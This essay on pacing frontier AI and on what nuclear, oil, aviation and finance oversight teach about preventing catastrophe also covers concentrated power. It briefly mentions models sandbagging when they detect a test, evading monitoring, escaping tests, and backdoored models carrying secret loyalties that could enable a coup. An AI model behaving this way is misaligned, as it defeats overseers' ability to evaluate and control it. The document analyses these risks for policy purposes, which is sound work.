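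Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the idea of shared measures but doubted that pretraining loss was enough. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. According to his figures in a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

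Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. A limit might also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

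The objection about reinforcement learning seems the strongest, because it applies even to a company that obeys the limit in good faith. Kaplan would therefore also track what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but they are harder to compare between companies, and a model may perform below its full ability if it detects signs of a test.

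In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favour the limit despite similar worries. Their extreme example of cheating is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick easily, though subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. Larsen and colleagues expect the rules to improve as auditors discover such problems.

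They worry more about an overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan raised this too. If a limit held for a year while researchers kept finding better training methods, a company that broke it, or a thief who stole the methods, could make a year's progress in a few months. Safety researchers would have more time to study today's models but less time to study the more dangerous ones that followed. Whether they benefited overall would depend on how much they could learn from the earlier models. Larsen and colleagues still prefer the delay, and would reduce the overhang by also limiting research on better pretraining methods. That limit would be much harder to enforce, since a new method may be only a few lines of code.

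OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The same gaps make treaties between states hard to enforce, and the SAFE AI draft in Congress would fill some of them by letting the government set limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing down. A limit that held every company at its present level would protect the leader's position, even if the leader had proposed it for good reasons.

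## Have liability, insurance and inspection prevented disasters in other industries?

AI companies have asked each other to accept shared safety rules, as the owners of American nuclear plants did in 1979. The plant owners also agreed on who would inspect them and what would happen to a company that fell short. Their plants have since become much safer, as have oil tankers and airliners. But in each industry, new laws, technology and incentives arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the incentives achieved.

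### Nuclear owners who insure each other

In the 1950s electricity companies refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes owners carry insurance and limits what they can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of cover:

- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public.
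- If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- Beyond roughly $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims.

After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. But owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

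The cap is low compared with the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims get their money faster and more reliably than through an ordinary lawsuit.

The shared layer gives every owner a reason to worry about the others. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that this is why the industry began to police itself after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but the timing doesn't fit very well. Congress had added the shared layer in 1975, and Trout points out that owners formed no effective body of their own until after the accident. At the time of the accident, owners could owe only $5 million per reactor. The plant's own insurance covered all of the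 roughly $71 million in payments that followed, and no accident since has reached the shared layer either.

Reactor owners had much more to fear from a shutdown than from liability payments. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 91 per cent of the time and sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $400 million a year, more than twice the most its owner could owe today for an accident at another owner's plant. After Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

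A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, embarrassing facts about both began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

### Management by embarrassment

The nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are permanent inspectors and others work for rival companies, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. Those from rival companies also take good ideas back to their employers.

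*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations grades each plant from one to five. Once a year, its president shows the grades to all the chief executives in a closed meeting. Those with the best grades get praise and a plaque, while those with the worst have to sit through a frank discussion of their problems in front of their peers, which one chief executive called "management by embarrassment".

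INPO used to send its reports to the whole industry, but chief executives worried about the consequences of a leak, and the inspectors toned down their language. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said that discussions became more candid as a result.

A bad inspection can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Plant owners insure their plants against damage through their own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. A separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public and employs its own nuclear engineers. Sceptics point out that it was already insuring Three Mile Island before the accident. Trout suspects that mutuals do better because their customers own them, though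 one accident is not much evidence.

INPO's best-known success was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found that the managers were unwilling to enforce high standards, and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met him privately, but the problems continued. Finally, an industry panel criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

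INPO did not do this alone. It has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does, and the NRC had shut Peach Bottom in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Trout says INPO got the executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC, in what seems to be the same case.

### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors had about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985, and the NRC reports that the number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. The average reactor now activates its safety systems less than once a year outside tests, and the industry has had almost no significant safety events for more than 25 years, by the NRC's count. In 2024 the NRC put 85 of 94 reactors in its top performance category. The other nine had one or two problems of low safety significance, and results improved again the next year, according to the American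 Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

INPO was not the only reason for the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant and made owners report serious events immediately. The industry also consolidated. In 1991, 101 utilities had a stake in a nuclear plant, but by 2012 ten of them owned more than 70 per cent of the capacity and could apply the same procedures across their plants. Some state regulators began to reward owners for keeping their plants running, and staff became more experienced.

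A study that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants that had been worst before 1979. This could be because INPO was shaming the laggards, but it could also be because the NRC was watching them more closely, or because some had had a run of bad luck before 1979.

The evidence on meltdowns is thinner. A 1981 study inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious reactor-core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout says later accident data favoured the insurers, although they may have learned from Three Mile Island by then. American plants have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. At the insurers' old rate there would have been about 11 meltdowns, so the plants have almost certainly become safer. But even if the true rate were one in 1,500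 reactor-years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of a record this good, so the record can't show that the risk is as low as the government once thought.

A near miss in 2002 is a reason for caution about relying on inspection. Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. Neither the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' inspectors nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's had caught the corrosion in time.

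The US Navy improved its safety record without an insurer. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a certification system called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group audits the work. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since, whereas at the old rate it would have lost about 20. Such a large difference is unlikely to be luck, though modern submarines are also better built in other ways.

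### Oil spills before and after 1990

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims by the state and federal governments. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Under the Act, a shipowner must pay for the clean-up and damage even if nobody was careless. The Act caps this liability according to the ship's size, unless the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Ships must carry proof that their owners can pay up to the cap. States can impose higher liability. The Act also phased out single-hull tankers by 2015.

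No tanker has since spilled nearly as much oil in American waters. But figures from ITOPF, a body that tanker owners set up to respond to spills, show that spills have fallen everywhere. ITOPF counts spills of more than 700 tonnes as large.

| Decade | Large tanker spills per year, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1970s | about 25 |
| 1980s | about 9 |
| 1990s | about 8 |
| 2000s | about 3 |
| 2010s | about 2 |

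Tanker spills fell most steeply before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after governments had agreed on international rules for tanker design and operation. Satellite navigation and double hulls probably explain much of the later improvement. Liability did change some decisions. In 1990, for example, Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports. But other shipowners could still carry the oil, and some of them had less to lose if they were held liable.

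The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killed 11 people and released about 12 times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The Act limited an offshore operator's liability to $75 million, excluding clean-up costs. BP waived that limit and paid more than $60 billion. It was one of the few companies in the world that could pay for such a disaster, so an inability to pay damages does not explain why it took the risk. Its managers probably thought a blowout was too unlikely to worry about.

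A study of leaking petrol tanks offers clearer evidence that insurance can prevent harm. Some American states run funds that pay to clean up leaks, so a careless station pays no more than a careful one. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported in 2011 that when one state closed its fund and stations had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 per cent, which prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years. Insurers could inspect the tanks and charge more for old ones. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, by contrast, gets most of its money from a flat tax on each barrel, and Trout expects such funds to do nothing to encourage care.

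### Terrorism insurance and the federal backstop

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. O'Hare airport in Chicago had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover, and afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million. Trout and colleagues blame the sudden loss of cover for halting construction projects and grounding aircraft. They warn that insurers could also all withdraw at once after an AI accident that did $100 billion of direct damage, and that the resulting slowdown could cost the economy several trillion dollars in output.

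The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and committed the federal government to sharing very large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policies.

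The programme did what Congress wanted. The share of large firms with terrorism cover rose from about a quarter in 2003 to about 60 per cent within a few years, according to the insurance broker Marsh, and the programme paid no claims in its first two decades. These figures don't show that it prevented any attacks. Premiums don't deter terrorists, because the potential targets pay them, and better security at one building may only divert an attack to another. Free federal cover also gives insurers less reason to demand precautions against the largest attacks, though it keeps businesses running after a shock.

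### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots.

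The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but few pilots wanted to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before they share the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. NASA has received about two million reports.

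Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Victims still get compensation. On most international flights, an airline owes up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured, whether or not it was at fault.

Nielsen reports that deaths per passenger fell by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, which means the risk halved about every nine years. Nielsen credits the market, but engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in simulators, and regulators required alarms that warn crews when they are too close to the ground. Nobody has separated these effects. The reporting scheme probably helped, because it lets airlines fix a problem before anyone dies.

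The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

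### Raters and insurers before 2008

The financial crisis happened even though many people were checking American banks. Credit rating agencies graded the securities that banks built out of mortgages, but the banks paid for the grades and could take their business to another agency, whereas a nuclear plant can't switch from INPO to a more lenient body. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Regulators made matters worse by letting banks hold less capital against securities with high grades.

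Having money at risk doesn't lead an insurer to guard against a danger it doesn't believe in. The insurance company AIG failed even though it had a great deal to lose. Its financial products unit had guaranteed nearly $80 billion of securities linked to mortgages and other loans. The unit collected fees every year and set aside almost nothing, because its models showed practically no chance of a loss. When house prices fell across the country, the losses came all at once, and the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the company.

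Taylor and Wolak blame part of the 2008 financial crisis on regulatory capture. Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives and paid well-known economists to argue that it posed little risk to taxpayers. Taylor and Wolak also think banks had less reason than nuclear plant owners to police each other. One accident could close every reactor, because the country can make electricity in other ways, but no government would close every bank.

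Nuclear plant operators can have a strong financial incentive to postpone a safety shutdown. Many plants now sell electricity at market prices, which reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in Texas in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour makes nearly $3 million an hour.

Insurance can also be profitable without making anyone safer. Trout notes that American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in 2017, despite two huge attacks that year. The insurers had estimated their total losses well and excluded many of the worst cases from coverage. Some also hired lawyers who helped customers hide damning information after a breach, which reduces claims without reducing harm.

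### Which conditions hold for AI and biology?

Airlines and nuclear plants learned from frequent small failures, because the same misheard instruction or stuck valve can cause a disaster on another day. AI developers also have small failures to learn from, such as agents that escape from tests, but their models change so quickly that the lessons may not last. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens report roughly 200 possible releases or exposures a year. People can learn a lot about accidents from these reports, but very little about what a terrorist would do.

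INPO also had few members, and none could leave. In 2010 it inspected 26 companies, all of which needed a licence and insurance. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely, whereas most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and so lost nothing by sharing a good idea. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. The Forum would also have no power over someone who had downloaded an open model. An association of high-security laboratories would also be small, but somebody making a weapon in a rented room wouldn't be a member.

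Liability depends on tracing harm to whoever caused it. Chemists can often match spilled oil to a particular tanker, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether covid began with a laboratory accident. AI falls in between. A developer's records may show what its own model did, but if criminals attack a power grid with a modified open model, investigators may never find out which model they used.

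Neither AI nor high-risk laboratory research has an insurer with much to lose from a disaster. Most policies exclude the worst AI disasters or cover only a small part of the damage. Governments own or fund many of the riskiest laboratories, and a government that bears its own losses has no outside insurer to raise its premiums.

The threat of closure strongly motivated the owners of nuclear plants, but it may be weak for AI. If governments decide that their economies and armed forces depend on AI, the companies that make it will, like the banks, be too important to close. In biology, a threat to stop only certain work can be credible. In 2014, after several laboratory accidents, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It didn't resume funding them until the end of 2017, though most other biological research continued.

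Confidential reporting has fewer prerequisites than insurance. Trout and colleagues want NIST, the American standards agency, to run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's. It could start without an insurer or a court that can trace the harm, but employees and their companies would have to trust it. That trust would be hard to win if courts also made companies pay for near misses, as Weil proposes. Congress could bar courts from using the reports as evidence, as it does with the conclusions of air accident investigators. Courts could still use evidence from other sources.

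## Does preventing catastrophe require dangerous concentrations of power?

An insurer can refuse to cover a reckless company and a regulator can fine it, but neither can stop every attempt to cause a catastrophe. An institution able to stop every attempt would need enormous power, and critics think it might cause a catastrophe itself. Its leaders could make themselves impossible to remove, its staff could misuse what they knew about everyone else, or it could make an honest mistake that nobody was free to correct.

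### When the protector is the danger

According to Wismayer, Luke Kemp argues that rulers came to dominate others where they could seize and store wealth such as grain, keep the best weapons to themselves, and stop their subjects from leaving. A world authority with data on everyone and the only heavy weapons would have the first two advantages, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

Cremer and Kemp add that armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states are the most likely to create catastrophic technology and also control most surveillance. They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. In 2014, an official American oversight board found no terrorism case in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference, but it judged that a surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad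 had been valuable.

Insiders have abused such systems. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency told the Senate of 12 cases over ten years in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance. On his first day with access, one man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. Twelve is few for such a large agency, but several cases were discovered only because the culprit confessed, so there were probably others.

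Buterin thinks central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points out that research funded by major governments may have started the covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack may turn to a protector who then stays in power permanently.

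A mistake does more harm when everyone is forced to make it. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, China's government imposed the same bad farming methods on the whole country and punished officials who reported shortages. Tens of millions of people starved. In 1961 China bought wheat from Canada and Australia, which had not copied its methods. If a world government imposed such a mistake everywhere, there would be no unaffected country to buy food from.

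The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could also last much longer than earlier tyrannies, because its subjects could not compare their lives with those of people abroad. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

Bostrom raises most of these objections himself. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress". He calls his own idea of a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate, and letting each official see only the information the job requires.

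Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely, because it could forestall a worse project begun in a panic. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million was a plotter, that would put about 830,000 innocent people in prison worldwide. But the same frightened public might demand the same arrests from a government that had built its system calmly, and that government would be better able to carry them out. Bostrom thinks some extra risk of tyranny might still be worth accepting.

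### Power without a world government

Power can also become concentrated without anyone building a central authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could turn a small economic lead into a very large one. If two economies both grow by 10 per cent a year, the one that starts 10 per cent larger stays 10 per cent larger. But if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, the gap widens, even though both economies follow the same path. In the table, B starts with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

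| Years from now | Size of A | Size of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 244 | 200 | 22% |
| 8 | 917 | 500 | 83% |
| 9 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 1,000% |

A is only about 11 months ahead of B on the same curve. No real economy could follow that curve to the end, because A would become infinitely large about a month after the last row. The lead would stop widening once shortages of energy, materials or anything else slowed growth. That might happen early, but a leader could use a temporary advantage to keep its position.

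*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) considers a leader that uses superintelligence to stop every other AI programme by force, perhaps in the name of safety, and then dominates everyone else permanently. Buterin criticises a milder plan, in which the United States would win the AI race and then make China accept limits on its chips. He thinks this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would prefer limits that apply equally to everybody.

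*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. But concentration alone doesn't prove that disaster will follow. Someone who predicts permanent tyranny has to explain why courts, elections, rivals and protests would all fail to correct it.

### How a small group could seize a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Bostrom notes that the plotters in the attempted Moscow coup of August 1991 at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building.

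Advanced AI could remove that obstacle. A government or company could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with AI systems, which may be cheaper and faster. If those systems obey whoever is at the top, nobody lower down can refuse an order. A head of state could then ignore an election result without persuading an army to go along with it.

An engineer or a hacker could also give the systems a secret loyalty by training a model to behave normally until it could help one person take power. If developers used that model to build later ones, the loyalty might carry over, and armed forces could adopt the systems without knowing about it.

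A group with sole access to the best models could also use them to gain political power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a report's warning that one person might command millions of superintelligent systems. These systems could plan a campaign, write propaganda and search a constitution for loopholes. The group might use them for a sudden coup, or an elected leader might use them to weaken courts and opponents over several years.

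Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to forbid AI systems from helping with coups, and to have independent experts check models for secret loyalties. Security should be strong enough to make it hard for one insider to tamper with a model. Military systems should follow the law, and no single person should control many of them. Companies should also give several independent parties access to powerful capabilities so that, for example, a legislature or a court could use AI as good as the president's.

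That last safeguard conflicts with some plans for nonproliferation. A single, heavily guarded government project would make it harder for terrorists to steal a model, but it would give the people in charge the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Sharing the model with five institutions would weaken that monopoly but give thieves five targets. Letting the institutions use the model through a monitored service, without a copy of the weights, would reduce the conflict, although whoever ran the service could switch it off.

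Nobody has seized a state in this way, and the argument depends on armies automating much of their work before anyone has learned to check the systems. Repression requires much less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarian rule didn't correspond to the type of government. These features included pooling large amounts of personal data, relying too much on automated decisions, and gaps in oversight. The systems didn't have to be advanced or even accurate. Democracy alone is therefore not enough reason to trust a country with a surveillance system.

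### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric systems, an alternative to both central government and private markets. In these systems, many bodies with overlapping responsibilities make decisions independently. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small American police forces into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared forces serving similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large, centralised force did better overall. Some services did benefit from scale, but small forces could share a crime laboratory or radio network and still patrol their own streets.

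She also studied how people share things that anyone can use up, such as fish, forests and irrigation water. Many communities had managed these well for centuries, although economists had often assumed that users would ruin them unless a government took charge or somebody owned them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let each farmer send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, and everyone could check that number.

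Ostrom found that the successful arrangements had certain conditions in common. SESMAD, a database of case studies, groups them under eight headings. In plain terms:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- What people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Users help to make the rules.
- Users, or people who answer to them, watch for cheating, and penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
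- Disputes are cheap to settle.
- Higher authorities let the community govern itself.
- Larger systems have several levels, each dealing with problems of its own size.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, looked at 91 studies of these principles and found good support for them.

Small penalties for a first offence make sense only when everyone can survive that offence. A shared pasture can survive a few cheats. Suppose instead that 40 laboratories share a safety rule, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year. On average, two will break it each year. If each breach does a little damage, the other laboratories can fine the offenders and carry on. But if a single breach could release a pathogen that kills millions, small penalties are inadequate, because the chance of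 at least one breach is 87 per cent a year. It is also hard to keep outsiders from using knowledge that is already public.

Overlapping bodies are more useful when any one of them can prevent the harm. Buterin uses this idea in his emergency brake for AI chips, which would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The number of approvals required matters a great deal. The table assumes that each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of being controlled by someone who would misuse its vote.

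| Approvals needed to keep the chips running | Chance that misused votes could stop all the chips | Chance that misused votes could keep them running in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 27% | 0.1% |

The last row shows Buterin's version, which makes it very hard to keep a dangerous AI running but lets any one of the three bodies halt the world's industrial AI or threaten to. Because each approval covers every chip or none, no body could switch off only a rival's chips. The table is too optimistic if one superpower could pressure all three bodies at once.

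### Inspection that reveals only what is needed

Inspectors would have less power to abuse if they learned less about the people they inspect. DNA screening is one place to try this. A company that orders synthetic DNA may want to keep the sequence secret because it could be very valuable as a medicine. The people who keep the list of dangerous sequences also want to keep it secret, because it could help an attacker.

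SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a Swiss foundation, protects both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key, then scramble the pieces further. The service has scrambled its list with the same key, so identical pieces still match after scrambling. It can therefore report a match without reading the order, and the supplier never sees the list.

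SecureDNA's developers reported in 2024 that they had tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The test was small, covering only about 2 per cent of the length of one human genome, but it shows that the method works on real orders. However, a secret list gives whoever controls it a small power, because they could add a harmless sequence to find out who was working on that sequence.

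Nuclear weapons inspectors face a similar problem. They must confirm that an object is a real warhead before a country gets credit for dismantling it, without learning how the warhead works. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test, which proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The inspectors fire neutrons at the warhead, and detectors behind it count how many get through. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 through at one point and 700 at another. Before the test, the owners secretly set the first detector to start at 700 and the second at 300. If the warhead is genuine, both finish at 1,000, and the inspectors can't tell which part was thicker. If a fake lets 500 through at the first point, that detector finishes at 1,200 instead of 1,000.

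The owners could try to load the detectors so that a fake would pass. To prevent this, they must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on one already known to be genuine. A set loaded to suit the fake would give the wrong result on the genuine warhead, so the owners would be caught half the time. After ten tests, their chance of escaping detection would be about one in a thousand.

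Researchers later built a working version and tested it on metal blocks, but no arms treaty has used it. Inspectors would also need one warhead they knew to be genuine, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile.

Both methods can be used to answer a narrow question about an object that somebody has handed over. They help much less with the surveillance Bostrom discusses, which has to detect suspicious behaviour that nobody has described in advance. Encryption also cannot protect people from a government that forces all the keyholders to cooperate.

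### Would a jury choose better?

Kemp would give more of these decisions to ordinary people. He told Wismayer that 100 Americans picked by lottery would almost certainly have rejected the first atomic test if they had known of the fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of this kind to examine policies on catastrophic risk, arguing that a varied group often judges better than a more uniform group of experts.

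If 101 jurors judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each juror's chance is only 40 per cent, the majority's falls to about 2 per cent. An assembly therefore magnifies whatever its members tend to believe, and having many members offers little protection if they all listen to the same misleading expert.

Citizens' assemblies have handled difficult questions well, but they can give good advice and still have no power. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 people and a judge recommended much more liberal abortion laws. The next year, the country voted by 66 per cent to 34 to remove its constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change, and President Macron promised to forward all but three without changes. The members later gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10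 for how it had treated their proposals.

The public may not be as cautious as Kemp expects. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. They might have changed their minds after a week of discussion, but nobody has tested that. A jury deciding on the atomic test would also have had to learn the war's most important secret. And an assembly that meets over several weekends can't respond to a danger that leaves only hours to act. Assemblies seem better suited to deciding in advance what an emergency authority may do.

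### Do governments give emergency powers back?

For about three centuries, Roman dictators stepped down within six months. In 82 BC Sulla took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Cremer and Kemp see the fall of the Roman Republic as part of a wider pattern they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to strengthen their own authority. They cite a study that found that the more emergency powers leaders used after natural disasters, the more people died, after allowing for the disaster's severity.

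In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that increase may be due to the crisis itself, since wars and economic collapse can damage a democracy even without a declared emergency. Many countries also recovered their freedoms despite the higher risk.

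Britain detained people without trial during the Second World War and gave up that power in May 1945. But it kept wartime identity cards until 1952, abolishing them after a motorist who had refused to show his to a policeman took the case to court. In India, Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975 and jailed more than 100,000 people. She called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The new government changed the constitution to make such an emergency harder to declare.

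A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, which is supposed to avoid relying on a leader's misjudgement. How well these clauses have worked depends heavily on who can renew the law.

| Emergency power | Who could renew it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Enabling Act, 1933 (four years) | A parliament with no opposition left | Renewed until the Nazis fell |
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 (one year) | The president alone | Renewed every year for more than four decades |
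| US Patriot Act, 2001 (some parts, four years) | Congress | Most of those parts became permanent in 2006; one used to collect phone records lapsed in 2020 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, 2020 (two years) | Ministers and Parliament | Most of its temporary powers expired on time |

Time limits work best when the people who must approve a renewal are informed, are free to refuse and have a reason to refuse. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed secret surveillance programmes. Before his disclosures, most of the public had no way of knowing about the programmes and so could not object to them.

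### How much tyranny would safety be worth?

Suppose that a surveillance system would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Since it would reduce the risk of devastation by six percentage points and increase the risk of tyranny by four, it would be worth having only if tyranny was less than one and a half times as bad as devastation. Somebody who expects humanity to recover from devastation in a few decades, but never from a world tyranny, should reject it. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

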